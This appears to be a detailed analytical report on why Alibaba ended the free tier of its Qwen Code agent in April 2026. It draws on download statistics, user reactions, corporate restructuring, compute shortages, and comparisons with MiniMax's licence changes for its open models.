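The newer models in the Token Plan can use credits much faster than Qwen3.6-Plus did. Alibaba Cloud's *Model inference pricing* lists Qwen3.7-Max at ¥12 for input and ¥36 for output, so the thousand requests that cost ¥46 with Qwen3.6-Plus would cost ¥258. But a better model may need fewer tokens, so a higher price per token doesn't always mean a higher bill. TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026) reports that when Alibaba released Qwen4-Max in November, it put the average cost of a task on its own Work360 test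 at ¥11.16, down from ¥26.58 with Qwen3.8-Max. Alibaba attributed the drop to both lower prices and fewer tokens. At that average cost and 100 credits to the yuan, the ¥39 plan would cover about 18 such tasks a month.

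## What users' tools, complaints and download counts show

Alibaba appears never to have published how many people used the free tier, so the available evidence is indirect. Outside developers built software that used the free tier, a few users wrote about losing it, and public registries count Qwen Code downloads.

### Other programs that used the free tier

Like Roo Code and AISBF, OpenClaw was an outside program that could use a free Qwen login. It is an open-source AI assistant that people run on their own machines and message through apps such as Telegram. A dated copy of its documentation shows that it had a help page for the Qwen login by 17 January 2026. Another copy of the page lists 2,000 free requests a day, for one model that writes code and one that reads images.

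OpenClaw dropped the free Qwen login in late March, more than two weeks before Alibaba closed the free tier. In its release notes for version 2026.3.28, OpenClaw calls the login "deprecated", directs users to Model Studio and thanks pomelo-nwu for the change. A developer of the same name revised Qwen Code's advice on the day of the quota cut. Such thanks usually go to whoever wrote the change, so somebody who worked on Qwen Code probably removed the login from OpenClaw. At the time, Qwen was still advertising 1,000 free requests a day in its own program. OpenClaw gives no reason in the notes, and it is unclear whether Alibaba asked for the change or objected to people using the free login in other programs.

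Some OpenClaw users ran scheduled jobs on the free tier while they were away. Free logins expired every week or two, and the jobs then failed until someone signed in again. ClawHub's *Qwen Portal Auth Helper*, an add-on for OpenClaw, was created because of this problem.

Developers also wrote several plugins for OpenCode, another open-source coding agent. *Qwen Code OAuth Plugin for OpenCode*, by gustavodiasdev, advertised 1,000 free requests a day with Qwen3.6-Plus and "No API key or credit card required!" Web search had a separate quota of 1,000 a day. Alibaba released that model on 2 April, so the developer must have updated the page in the free tier's last two weeks or later. OpenClaw's removal of the login had evidently not deterred other developers.

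Socket's *opencode-qwen-cli-auth* describes a plugin by Geoff Hammond that could hold several Qwen accounts and switch to another when one reached its quota. Alibaba set the quota per account, so a person with three accounts would have had 3,000 requests a day in early April. The plugin also labelled its requests as coming from Qwen Code. If Alibaba relied on that label to sort its traffic, it would not have known how much came from other programs.

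Few people seem to have used these plugins. gustavodiasdev's had 1,352 downloads in the month to mid-April, about 0.3% of the monthly figure for Qwen Code itself, according to *opencode-qwencode-auth* in the ecosyste.ms package index. bad-noodles and dvaJi each started a plugin in March, and the two had one GitHub star between them. Socket's page for Hammond's plugin shows 53 downloads a week, but that figure is from late May, after the free tier had ended.

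A few users can send a great many requests if their agents run all day. OpenCode also sent more requests than Qwen Code did, according to *OpenCode Qwen Proxy*, whose developer limited the proxy to one request a second to stay within Alibaba's limit of 60 a minute. OpenClaw may have mattered far more than all the plugins together, but its free login came with the program, so plugin download counts don't include it.

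Some tokens from the free service may still have worked six weeks after the closure. OpenClaw's help page *Qwen OAuth*, online by late May, is for people who still had one, and warns them that the token may not be renewable. But OpenClaw may have kept the option without checking whether anyone could still use it.

### What users wrote about the closure

According to ai-suka, a user called dhruv_ahuja posted "Tell HN: Qwen Free Tier Is Discontinued" on 16 April, the day after the closure, on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The fullest account by someone who lost access is Ludditus' *The free AI coding agents are getting scarce* (2026), published five days later.

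Ludditus, a blogger, used Qwen Code to improve a small program for reading comic strips. Moonshot's chatbot Kimi had recommended it over Moonshot's own coding agent, partly because of the 1,000 free requests. Ludditus liked Qwen Code and never reached the limit. The blog gives call counts for two sessions, 117 and 355. Both exceeded the later quota of 100, so the quota cut alone would have ended this kind of use.

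The main complaint was the lack of notice. Ludditus missed the quota cut and learned of the closure only afterward, from the warning in the program, writing, "This isn't how you discontinue an offer in a civilized way!" The blog post's claim that Alibaba never told users anything is exaggerated, since Qwen announced the cut in the README. But people who have already installed a program have little reason to reread its README, and a message in the terminal two days earlier would have reached far more of them.

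The warning that Ludditus copied matches ai-suka's longer version, which makes it more likely that the shorter one in *try qwen-code* came from a different release of the program.

In *OpenCode插件-atomcode-auth*, a forum thread about free access to another company's models, a Chinese developer recalls spending two weeks on a private plugin for free Qwen access and getting one day's use out of it. On the evening the developer finished the plugin, Alibaba announced that the quota would fall to 100 the next day and that free use would end two days later.

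This is only one person's memory, but it supports the longer notice in the Juejin post, in which Qwen gave the closing date along with the quota cut. If the evening was 13 April, the date on Qwen's notice, the smaller quota began on 14 April and lasted about a day. People who followed the news had roughly two days' warning, though people like Ludditus had none.

Price came up less than might be expected, and neither Ludditus nor the Chinese developer objected to the $50 Coding Plan in particular. Ludditus would not pay for a coding agent at any price, because paid services also receive the user's code and can close accounts with little explanation. The Chinese developer joked that only someone with no money would put so much time into getting a model for free.

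Neither mentioned region or payment barriers, although the free tier had spared people some of these. gustavodiasdev advertised that no credit card was needed. *try qwen-code* noted that an Alibaba Cloud account required real-name verification, while the browser login needed only a qwen.ai account. For a student without a bank card, or someone whose documents Alibaba wouldn't accept, these barriers could matter more than the price.

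The closure also lost Alibaba some trust. The blogger Ludditus concluded that the company "cannot be trusted" and ruled it out as a paid supplier. Such reactions would be a problem if Alibaba hoped to turn free users into customers, but one angry blogger who wasn't going to pay anyway is weak evidence of lost sales.

Ludditus also tried running a small version of Google's Gemma 4 at home, on an ordinary laptop, where it produced six tokens a second. At that speed, a 500-token reply takes about 83 seconds, and fixing a small bug with five such requests takes about seven minutes. Ludditus called it "useless" and moved to Gemini CLI.

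Other people took the news calmly. The Juejin post, which had 148 readers when somebody copied it, repeated the notice and went straight on to setting up OpenRouter. Sean thought headlines such as "Free Qwen Is Dead" were exaggerated, because the program and the weights were still free. In the forum thread, someone, apparently the same Chinese developer, cheerfully remarked that free users had at least given Alibaba training data, so both sides had benefited.

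None of that defends how Alibaba handled the closure, and ai-suka, which praised it, is an AI agent that had no free access to lose. People who switched provider or stopped using the program mostly had no reason to write anything, so these few posts can't show which reaction was most common.

### Downloads before and after the closure

Most of the available numbers come from npm, the public registry where developers publish JavaScript programs, including Qwen Code. The table combines figures from ecosyste.ms, DepScope's page on Qwen Code, and Amplifying, a site that tracks coding agents. The ecosyste.ms figure of 498,793 downloads for a month is about 116,000 a week.

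| Period in 2026 | npm downloads a week | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Month to about 25 April (average) | about 116,000 | ecosyste.ms |
| Week to about 30 April | 105,126 | DepScope |
| One week in June | 83,956 | Amplifying's *Coding Agents* |
| Four weeks to 18 October (average) | 74,020 | Amplifying |

Weekly downloads were 28% lower in June than in the month around the closure. The closure could easily explain this, since people who wanted free requests no longer had a reason to install the program. But the starting figure may have been unusually high, because that month included the free release of Qwen3.6-Plus and only about ten days after the closure. And in the last week of April, about two weeks after the free tier ended, downloads were only about 10% below the monthly average.

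October's figure for the latest week, 45,040 downloads, is much lower than June's, probably because Amplifying collected it before npm had finished counting. Other agents in Amplifying's npm table also had very low counts that week. OpenAI's Codex had 4 million downloads against a four-week average of 16.7 million, and Anthropic's Claude Code had 2.5 million against 9 million. If Qwen Code's four-week average includes that week, the other three weeks averaged about 83,700 downloads, almost the same as in June.

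Amplifying also gives a total of 4,471,434 downloads since July 2025, or about 69,000 a week over some 65 weeks. Downloads fell after the spring but didn't collapse, and even the October average is above that overall weekly average.

### Why downloads are not users

npm counts a download each time a computer fetches the package, whoever or whatever asked for it. A person who installs the program on two machines and updates each of them five times can add 12 downloads. Qwen updated the program often: DepScope lists 412 versions in the first nine months, or about ten a week, although these include test versions that most users would never install.

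Automated systems add many more downloads. Companies often test code on a fresh virtual computer after each change, and install every tool again each time. About 1,100 such systems, each installing Qwen Code 15 times a day, would produce 116,000 downloads a week without any new users. Codex had 130.5 million downloads in its peak week, nearly eight times its recent average, probably because of automated installs rather than a sudden rush of new programmers.

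The npm download count also misses some users. Qwen Code has its own installer and is available through Homebrew, a package manager popular on Macs, and FreshPorts lists a version for the FreeBSD operating system. Amplifying warns that its figures exclude these installation methods, as well as mirrors (copies of the registry on other servers) and code editor extensions. If many people switched from npm to Qwen's installer over the summer, npm downloads would have fallen even if Qwen Code lost no users. OpenClaw and OpenCode users could also have used the free tier without installing Qwen Code.

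So the fall after April could reflect the closure, a change in how people installed the program, fewer updates, or competition from other agents. A better measure would be a daily count, by login method, of people who signed in and sent a request, but only Alibaba would have that data.

Download counts are more useful for rough comparisons between agents. In June, Codex had about 130 times as many downloads as Qwen Code, and Google's Gemini CLI had nearly nine times as many. Even after months of generous free access, Qwen Code was not one of the most popular agents, at least on npm.

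### Activity on GitHub

Qwen Code had 22,166 GitHub stars in late April, according to ecosyste.ms, an average of roughly 80 a day since its launch. From 25 August to 24 October it gained 1,353 more, or about 22 a day, according to Trendshift, a site that tracks GitHub projects. Projects tend to collect stars fastest when they are new, so growth might have slowed this much even if the free tier had stayed open.

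Alibaba had stopped paying for free requests, but it clearly hadn't abandoned the program. The developers merged 2,562 pull requests in those 61 days, or 42 a day. Between the arrival of browser login in August 2025 and the closure, GitHub's numbering rose by only about 12 a day, even counting discussion threads and changes that the project never accepted.

Amplifying also counts work on public GitHub projects that carries Qwen Code's signature, which is a closer measure of actual use. By 9 June it had attributed about 99,000 commits (saved sets of changes) and pull requests to the program, an average of over 2,000 a week since launch. In the week to 11 October it found 768 signed commits, 12.6% more than the week before. That is less than half the earlier average, but it excludes pull requests, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Amplifying also rates its confidence in the data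 as low because Qwen Code signs its work inconsistently. Both counts omit private code, which includes most of what companies write.

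## What Alibaba's other decisions suggest about its reasons

Alibaba reportedly wanted to manage usage and costs, and it could have had at least four reasons. The company may have been short of chips or money. It may have objected to other programs using the free login, or wanted developers to buy its paid products. The closure may also have been part of a shift from open models to proprietary ones. These reasons can overlap, since a company short of chips has more reason to save them for paying customers.

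Alibaba's executives talked a lot that spring about chips and revenue, and unnamed sources told reporters about disputes over open models. None of them mentioned Qwen Code's free tier, so any link between these issues and the end of free access is an inference, based mostly on timing.

### New leaders at Qwen

Junyang Lin, who had headed Qwen since 2022, resigned in a post on X on 4 March 2026, Beijing time, six weeks before the free tier closed. Willison (2026), in *Something is afoot in the land of Qwen*, called Lin key to the release of Qwen's open-weight models and suspected, without confirmation, that a reorganization had prompted his resignation. A day later, CnTechPost's *Alibaba CEO reaffirms open-source AI strategy after exec departures* (2026) reported that Alibaba planned to split the Qwen team into several independent units, which left Lin with much less to manage.

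Binyuan Hui, who led Qwen's work on coding models, also left. According to Yicai Global's *Qwen AI Head's Departure Is Linked to Intense Internal Race, Insider Says*, Hui had joined Meta in January. But the Chinese outlet 36Kr, which Willison quotes, lists Hui among those who announced their departure with Lin. Either way, two of the people most responsible for the models behind Qwen Code had left by April. Nothing suggests that either had a say over the free tier.

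Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told staff on 5 March that the company would "continue to adhere to its open-source model strategy", according to Yicai Global. On 16 March, Wu combined the lab that develops Qwen, the business that sells access to models, and several AI apps into a new group, Alibaba Token Hub, according to CnTechPost's *Alibaba restructures AI business under new group* (2026). Wu leads the group directly, and Alibaba (2026) later said its purpose was to sharpen the focus on "Model-as-a-Service", or selling the use of models on Alibaba's servers. On 8 April, five days before the quota cut, Wu turned the lab into a business unit under Zhou Jingren, CnTechPost's *Alibaba restructures AI leadership, upgrades Tongyi Lab to business unit* (2026) reported.

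The Financial Times' *China’s Alibaba shifts towards revenue over open-source AI* connects these changes. According to its unnamed sources, senior managers had pressured Lin over the resources going into open models, especially after MiniMax, Zhipu and Moonshot released models that beat Qwen at coding. One source said that Lin's team focused too much on open source, "which doesn't provide value for the cloud business", and that Zhou would align model development with revenue goals. Alibaba declined to comment. The article is undated, but a number in its audio file's name looks like a timestamp for 11 April, two days before the quota cut.

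This is the best evidence that Alibaba's priorities changed shortly before the closure, but the sources may have been taking sides in an internal dispute. Members of the Qwen team told 36Kr that they had far fewer resources than competitors, which seems inconsistent with the complaint that the team was using too many resources.

The new leadership also can't have started the cuts, because Qwen halved the free quota and added the paid Coding Plan to Qwen Code in early February, when Lin was still in charge. Zhou was also already an insider, since Lin had reported to Zhou from 2022, according to Caixin (2026).

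### A shortage of chips or money

If free requests were using hardware that Alibaba needed elsewhere, demand should have been growing faster than supply, and paying customers should have noticed the shortage too.

Demand was growing fast. On the results call of 19 March, Wu said that token use on Model Studio had grown sixfold in three months, according to VectorShift's transcript. Caixin's *Alibaba Overhauls Its AI Strategy in High-Stakes Agent Race* (2026) attributes a surge in demand for computing to the popularity of OpenClaw. On the next call, on 13 May, Wu spoke of "an environment of compute scarcity", in remarks that Alibaba Cloud published. In the results for the quarter to September, management still described a global shortage, with supply especially tight in China, according to AlphaSense's *Alibaba Group Holding Ltd Earnings*.

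Executives had a reason to emphasize the shortage, because Alibaba makes its own AI chips. Its chip unit, T-Head, had shipped 470,000 by February, and Wu told investors in May that this supply would help Alibaba's growth and margins while chips were scarce. But Alibaba's treatment of paying customers suggests the shortage was real. By May it had raised prices for some AI services, according to ABC News' *China's Alibaba reports 38% jump in AI and cloud revenue*, and in November it was still rationing new Coding Plan subscriptions.

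Alibaba could have had a shortage of computing power in April even though it had idle machines in February. It was using only about 50% of its computing resources around Lunar New Year, in mid-February, because separate divisions each held their own, according to an AI-generated digest that Caixin publishes with its article. If demand doubled every five weeks, hardware that was half idle then would have been full by late March. This is a rough calculation, since Model Studio was only one user of the hardware and its growth may have slowed.

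A rough comparison with OpenRouter's traffic suggests that the free tier was probably a modest part of Alibaba's total load, unless OpenClaw users added a great deal to it. According to the same digest, OpenRouter's customers sent a record 1.4 trillion tokens a day through Qwen3.6-Plus. At 20,500 tokens per request, someone who used the full free quota of 1,000 requests a day would use 20.5 million tokens, so it would take about 68,000 such people to match OpenRouter's traffic for that one model. Qwen Code had about 116,000 npm downloads a week around the time of the closure, and few of those downloads can have been for people who made 1,000 requests every day.

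Lack of money is a weaker explanation, because Alibaba could have kept paying for the free tier if it had thought those users were worth the money. Its net income fell 66% in the December quarter, which would make any company look for savings, but it still held $42.5 billion in net cash. Its finance chief, Toby Xu, told investors in March that it would continue to invest substantially in Qwen. It had also just run a ¥3 billion Spring Festival promotion for the Qwen app, according to Caixin (2026). At Beijing list prices without caching, ¥3 billion would buy the full free quota for about 179,000 people every day for a year.

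Alibaba's later free offers are the best evidence against a severe shortage. From 1 to 22 June, every user of its Qoder platform got 200 free requests a day to Qwen3.7-Max, according to Qoder's *Qwen3.7-Max* (2026). Users could make these requests at any hour. The allowance was a fifth of Qwen Code's old quota, but at Beijing list prices, 200 such requests would cost about ¥52, compared with ¥46 for 1,000 requests to Qwen3.6-Plus. Qoder was selling the model at half price at the time, but even ¥26 per user per day is a lot to give away when hardware is scarce.

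On 23 June, Alibaba cut Qoder's prices for international users by 80% for Qwen3.7-Max and 60% for the smaller Qwen3.7-Plus, but only from 10 p.m. to 8 a.m. Beijing time. It called these hours off-peak and suggested that users in China, who got the discount in one Qoder product, queue up tasks before going to bed. Like the later night discount on its subscriptions, this suggests that Alibaba had idle hardware at night. Shen (2026), in *Alibaba slashes Qwen AI model price during US working hours*, points out that these hours are 10 a.m. to 8 p.m. on the US East Coast, and interprets the discount as a calculated move to win American customers. Both explanations could be true, since Alibaba would want to sell its idle capacity at night to people in another time zone.

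In September, Alibaba made Qwen3.8-Flash free on Qoder for 13 days, according to IT之家's *Qoder福利* (2026). This is weaker evidence against a shortage, because Qoder normally charges only a tenth of its base rate for Flash, so the model probably needs little hardware. The lower API prices that came with Qwen4-Max in November may reflect spare capacity, but they may also reflect cheaper computing or competition.

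A shortage in April that had eased by June would fit most of these decisions. But that explanation doesn't fit what management was still telling investors months later, unless the shortage was mainly at peak hours.

### Free use through other programs

If outside programs had been the main problem, Alibaba could have blocked them and kept the free tier for people who used Qwen Code itself, and it may have tried. In late March, a change that probably came from a Qwen Code developer removed the free login from OpenClaw. But Qwen Code's source code is public, so anyone could copy how it signed in, and at least one plugin labelled its requests as Qwen Code's. Closing the free tier was simpler than having to keep finding and blocking new programs.

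OpenClaw's role in the surge of demand gives this explanation some support, and so do Alibaba's conditions for the June offer on Qoder. The free requests worked only in Alibaba's own products, and only the first account to log in on each computer could use them. The second condition would have stopped people from switching between accounts, as one OpenCode plugin let them do on the Qwen free tier. But any company giving away an expensive model would want such a rule, so it doesn't prove that Alibaba had already had trouble with account switching.

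The end of iFlow CLI is harder to interpret. This free coding agent for the terminal, from a team affiliated with Alibaba, shut down on 17 April, two days after Qwen's free tier ended. It offered free access to Qwen3-Coder and to other companies' models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2 and DeepSeek's v3. Users could generate an API key and run the agent in automated jobs on GitHub, so iFlow was probably at least as exposed to unattended use as Qwen Code. iFlow gives no reason in its notice and does not mention Alibaba. The close dates suggest a common decision but don't establish one.

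Qwen's conduct counts against this explanation. Its notices did not mention misuse, and in early April it was encouraging unattended use by letting people schedule tasks. The cut to 100 requests also made little sense as a measure against outside programs, because it restricted ordinary Qwen Code users just as much. Outside use may well have made the free tier more expensive, but there is little evidence that Alibaba closed it for that reason alone.

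### Moving developers to paid products

Alibaba's executives said they wanted more revenue from models. In March, Wu told investors that selling access to models would become the cloud division's largest source of revenue. In May, Wu forecast that annualized revenue from AI models and applications would pass ¥10 billion in the June quarter and ¥30 billion by the end of the year.

It is less clear how profitable this business was. In April, the Financial Times called model services a small, low-margin part of cloud revenue, while Wu said in May that the high margins of models and applications were "becoming increasingly apparent". They were describing slightly different groups of products, and neither gave a figure. According to Alibaba's results, the cloud division's adjusted profit margin rose from 9% in the December quarter to 12% in the June quarter, but that margin covers everything the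 division sells.

Free users could not have contributed much towards those targets. If 100,000 of them had bought the Coding Plan at the Chinese price of ¥200 a month, a generous number given the download counts, they would have brought in ¥240 million a year, or 2.4% of the ¥10 billion. Alibaba may have worried more that the free tier discouraged developers in general from paying for a subscription, since they could get 1,000 requests a day for free. But according to Alibaba's May results, Model Studio's customer base had grown eightfold in a year, and the free tier was open for most of that time.

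Changes to Alibaba's other coding products also fit a plan to earn more from developers. Lingma, its coding assistant for users in China, had offered its individual Pro edition free for a limited time. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Quick start for Individual Edition*, the offer ended on 20 May and users moved automatically to the Basic edition. Lingma was renamed Qoder CN the same day. Within five weeks, Alibaba had ended free access to Qwen3.6-Plus in Qwen Code and to Lingma's Pro edition, and iFlow CLI had shut down. Qoder has had more than 5 million users since August 2025, according to CnTechPost's *Alibaba launches Qoder 1.0 to automate software development with AI agents*, and it became the main place for Alibaba's free offers to developers.

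Those offers look like advertising for Qoder's subscriptions. In June, users who had used up the 200 free requests could wait until the next day or pay half price to continue. In September, Qoder began giving users 100 credits for logging in each day, with no announced end date. The credits last 30 days, so a user who collects them every day can save up about 3,000. Of all Alibaba's later offers, this comes closest to a lasting free allowance for developers, although how much work it covers depends on the model. Alibaba was evidently still willing to give developers free use, as long as it was in a product that sold subscriptions.

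Alibaba has followed a similar pattern with the Qwen app. In August, it added paid plans for office tasks at ¥19 to ¥128 a month and kept basic access free, according to TechNode's *Alibaba’s Qwen App Introduces Paid Office Assistant Plans* (2026).

DeepLearning.AI's article *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* groups the end of free Qwen Code with the newer closed models and the turnover in Qwen's leadership, and concludes that Alibaba wants to earn money from its best models rather than reach as many people as possible. That reading is reasonable, but it is DeepLearning.AI's own inference.

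If Alibaba wanted to turn free users into customers, though, it handled the closure badly. It had just stopped selling its cheapest subscription. It gave users two days' notice, when a company trying to sell subscriptions would normally give more, and there is no sign that it offered former free users a discount, such as a cheap first month. Qwen's closure notices recommended two outside companies, OpenRouter and Fireworks AI, but did not mention Qoder.

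Wu had also given investors a reason for Alibaba to keep free users. On the March call, Wu said Alibaba needed more people to use its models because their use would provide data for improving them. Wu described this as a flywheel, since better models would attract more users. Programmers who used Qwen Code every day seem to be the sort of users Wu meant. Alibaba may have decided that it was getting enough data from paying customers, whose Coding Plan terms let it use what they send.

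The evidence therefore better fits a general decision by Alibaba to end free model use that had no sales purpose than a careful plan to turn Qwen Code's users into paying customers.

### Open and closed models

Before April, Alibaba was already publishing weights only for its weaker models, which is one thing a company turning away from open models would do. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Alibaba had kept its most capable line, Max, closed since it began in January 2025. AI Central reports that Alibaba also made its video model Wan available only by API from version 2.5, after two open versions with over 30 million downloads in total.

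Anyone could download the 397-billion-parameter model behind Qwen3.5-Plus, the predecessor of Qwen3.6-Plus, but the largest Qwen3.6 model on Qwen's own list of open releases has 35 billion parameters. The table combines that list with dates for the main closed models.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 16 February | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Open |
| 2 April | Qwen3.6-Plus | Closed |
| 16 April | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Open |
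| 22 April | Qwen3.6-27B | Open |
| May | Qwen3.7-Max | Closed |
| 12 August | Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | Open, with limits on large commercial users |
| 14 August | Qwen3.8-27B | Open |

Alibaba published Qwen3.6-35B-A3B the day after it closed the free tier, and Qwen3.6-27B six days later. Qwen says the 27-billion-parameter model beats its 397-billion-parameter model from February on all the major coding benchmarks. Willison gives the new model's size as 55.6 gigabytes, compared with 807 for the older one, and found that a version compressed to 16.8 gigabytes gave outstanding results for its size. By Qwen's own tests, people who lost their free requests on 15 April could within a week download a better coding model than any it had published in February. These releases are hard to reconcile with the idea that Alibaba was abandoning open models. They fit the account of one Financial Times source,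 who said Alibaba would keep its leading models proprietary but continue to release advanced open models in some areas.

A closed model can also be free, as Qwen3.6-Plus was for Qwen Code's users for two weeks. But closed weights make charging easier. Any company with enough hardware can run Qwen3-Coder and undercut Alibaba's price, and OpenRouter offered that model free. Only Alibaba can run Qwen3.6-Plus or let others run it, so it had more to gain from charging for that model than for the open ones it had offered before. A wish for revenue may explain both the closed models and the end of the free tier, without one having caused the other.

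### The plan to take a share of revenue

On 7 August, TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026) passed on a report from the Chinese site IT Home that Alibaba wanted a share of the revenue that large commercial users made with its next open-weight model. Companies that ran Qwen's open models in their own data centers had generally paid Alibaba nothing. Negotiations were continuing, and the percentage was not final.

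Alibaba previewed the model, Qwen3.8-Max, in July and started selling access to it on 2 August. It published the weights on 12 August, making Qwen3.8-Max the first Max model that anyone could download. Its custom licence resembles the short and very permissive MIT licence but adds conditions for large companies. Products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue have to credit the model, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. Companies that sell access to the model, or coding assistants built on it, need a separate licence from Alibaba once revenue passes $50 million a year.

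eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0* (2026) adds that internal use is exempt. A bank could therefore run the model for its own programmers without a separate licence, whatever its size, while a hosting company with $60 million in revenue could not sell access to it without one. The two articles leave it unclear whether the $50 million refers to the product's revenue or to the whole company's, which could make a big difference to a large company with a small AI service.

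Neither article mentions a percentage. Alibaba gave itself the right to demand payment from its largest commercial users, which is part of what IT Home had reported. Whether it takes a share of their revenue would depend on the separate licence it negotiates with each company.

The open version is also more limited than the one Alibaba sells. It accepts only text, and users can't turn off the reasoning it does before each answer, according to Qwen's model card. Its 2.4 trillion parameters would take about 2,400 gigabytes of memory at one byte each, so few people could run it themselves. eWeek sees the combination as a sales strategy in which small companies start with Qwen3.8-27B, which has an ordinary Apache 2.0 licence, and the successful ones eventually need the larger model and have to pay for it. But most companies would never reach $50 million in revenue from such products, and the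 exemption for internal use covers many that do.

The analyst Ben Thompson suggested that a speech by China's leader, Xi Jinping, encouraging open source may have influenced the decision to publish the model, as Willison noted in July. Competition is another possibility, since Moonshot had recently announced Kimi K3, an even larger open-weight model. If either influenced the decision, the August release is poor evidence of Alibaba's reasons in April, because its circumstances had changed.

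The release shows that Alibaba still saw open models as a way to reach developers. By August it had published more than 460 of them, with over 3 billion downloads (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*). Later that month it added Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight preview of the design planned for Qwen4.

When Qwen4-Max came out in November, Alibaba offered it through its own services, including Qoder. TechNode reported that the company planned to release smaller Qwen4 models as open source.

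## How the closure compares with decisions by MiniMax and American companies

On 15 April, the day Alibaba closed the free tier, the news site Decrypt linked the closure to a decision by MiniMax, another Chinese AI company. MiniMax had just released the weights of its model M2.7 under a licence that bans commercial use without written permission. Decrypt argued that two Chinese companies had withdrawn something free within about 48 hours, and that Chinese AI's reputation for openness was failing.

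The 48-hour figure fits only the gap between MiniMax's release and Qwen's quota cut. NVIDIA's *MiniMax M2.7* (2026) dates the release to 11 April, while other accounts give 12 April, perhaps because of time zones. The quota cut came one or two days after the release, and the closure three or four days after.

The short gap is probably a coincidence, because Alibaba had been reducing free use since February, well before MiniMax published M2.7.

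### The 30% figure

The figures in Decrypt's article for the growth of Chinese open models, from 1.2% to about 30%, come from *State of AI*, a study that OpenRouter published with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in December 2025. *State of AI* measured how OpenRouter's customers divided their tokens among models over about a year. Chinese open models' share of weekly tokens was as low as 1.2% in late 2024 and reached nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025, but it averaged about 13% over the whole period.

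OpenRouter's customers are mainly developers who want to choose among many models. Its figures leave out people who use a chatbot app, buy directly from a model's maker or run a model at home. They also leave out Qwen's free tier, because Qwen Code sent those requests straight to Alibaba.

Closing the free tier therefore could not have lowered this share. It could even have raised it, because Qwen sent its former free users to OpenRouter, which offered the open Qwen3-Coder model for free. MiniMax's licence is more relevant to the figure, because a company that wants to sell access to M2.7 through OpenRouter needs MiniMax's permission. But the study came out four months before either decision, so while it is good evidence that developers liked Chinese open models in 2025, it doesn't cover the models' reputation after April 2026.

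### What MiniMax allowed before M2.7

MiniMax had changed a licence before. When it released M2 in October 2025, the model's Hugging Face page listed the permissive MIT licence. In *YES!!*, a user called CyborgPaloma thanked the company for the choice. The user later returned to complain that MiniMax had switched to a modified MIT licence "after the fact without saying anything".

The repository supports the complaint. In *Update LICENSE*, a change recorded by rogeryoungh, MiniMax replaced the label "mit" with "modified-mit" and linked to a licence file on GitHub. The change is number 39 and CyborgPaloma's thread is number 12, which fits the order of events because Hugging Face numbers discussions and proposed changes together.

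*MiniMax MIT Variant 2025*, an entry in the public software licence catalogue ScanCode LicenseDB, preserves a version with one small addition to the MIT licence, a requirement that commercial products display the model's name on screen. This copy names M2.7 but has a copyright date of 2025, so MiniMax had probably reused the text from M2. Companies could sell products built on the model without paying MiniMax or asking its permission.

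Sources describe the licence of the next model, M2.5, differently. The European Open Source AI Index's *Minimax-M2.5* lists it as modified MIT, but ScanCode LicenseDB's *MiniMax Model License M2.5* reproduces a longer text from a file called LICENSE-MODEL and gives a release date of 13 February 2026. MiniMax may have used one licence for the code and the other for the weights.

The longer text also allows commercial use free of charge. Anyone who passes the model on, or offers a product that uses it, has to include a copy of the licence. The licence prohibits nine uses for everyone, including military use and fully automated decisions that harm someone's legal rights. MiniMax can end the licence if a user breaks its terms, but the text gives the company no right to end it at will.

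### When MiniMax changed the M2.7 licence

MiniMax changed M2.7's licence both before and after releasing the weights, though accounts differ on the timing. It replaced looser terms with a ban on commercial use shortly before the release and revised the wording afterward.

The permissive text in ScanCode's catalogue comes from a saved version of M2.7's own GitHub repository, where the file was called LICENSE-CODE. So MiniMax had prepared M2.7 with a licence that allowed commercial use, at least for the code. In a discussion on the model's Hugging Face page, a user linked to a second saved version, dated it to six hours before the public release and called it "so much more reasonable". Another user found that it contained a file called LICENSE-MODEL, the name MiniMax had used for M2.5. By then the repository had only one licence file, called LICENSE, which contained the ban.

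A user on NVIDIA's developer forum independently noticed the same change. In the thread *MiniMax M2.5 released (not available on HuggingFace as of now)*, the user wrote that the repository had "a proper license" until MiniMax changed it, apparently moments before release.

The six-hour interval depends on one user's reading of the history, but the order of events is fairly certain, so the public probably never received M2.7 under the looser terms. MiniMax changed the planned terms late enough that the old files were still in the history, but it didn't take back a permission that people were already using. The relabelling of M2 is a better example of a company changing terms after release, and some of the confusion may come from mixing up the two models.

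### What the new licence prohibited

MiniMax's new licence for M2.7 kept the opening of the MIT licence but limited use to "non-commercial purposes". Anyone who wanted to use the model commercially had to email MiniMax for written authorization, and then display "Built with MiniMax M2.7" on a website, in the product or in its documentation.

Most of the argument was about the definition of commercial use. The licence defines it as any use "primarily intended for commercial advantage or monetary compensation". The examples it gives are paid products that rely on the model, commercial use of an API that serves it, and commercial use of a modified version.

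A company that rents out access to M2.7 is clearly covered. It is much less clear whether a programmer who runs the model on a private machine to write a program for later sale is covered too. That was the first question in the Hugging Face discussion, and it matters for a coding model because many people write code for money.

One user applied the strict interpretation to a hypothetical person who uses M2.7 at the weekend to fix a graphics driver and contributes the fix to Linux, which Google and Amazon then run on their commercial servers. On this user's reading, Linux would now contain code that violated MiniMax's licence.

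That goes further than the licence's text, which restricts uses of the model and of "derivative works" but does not class code written by the model as a derivative work. The person in the example also wanted a working graphics driver, not commercial advantage. But a company's lawyer would have had trouble ruling out the strict interpretation, and many companies would have avoided the model.

Users also objected to the name of the new licence, which MiniMax had again called "modified MIT" although the MIT licence explicitly allows people to sell copies of the software. In another discussion on MiniMax's page, a user said the model was proprietary and that calling it open source was deceptive. Others replied that MiniMax was giving away a model worth millions and that people were complaining about the packaging. The critics were right about the term, because open-source licences must allow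 commercial use.

### Ryan Lee's explanation

Ryan Lee, MiniMax's head of developer relations, answered the criticism on X and on Hugging Face. He published the X post on 13 April, the day Qwen cut its quota, according to the timestamp encoded in the post's URL.

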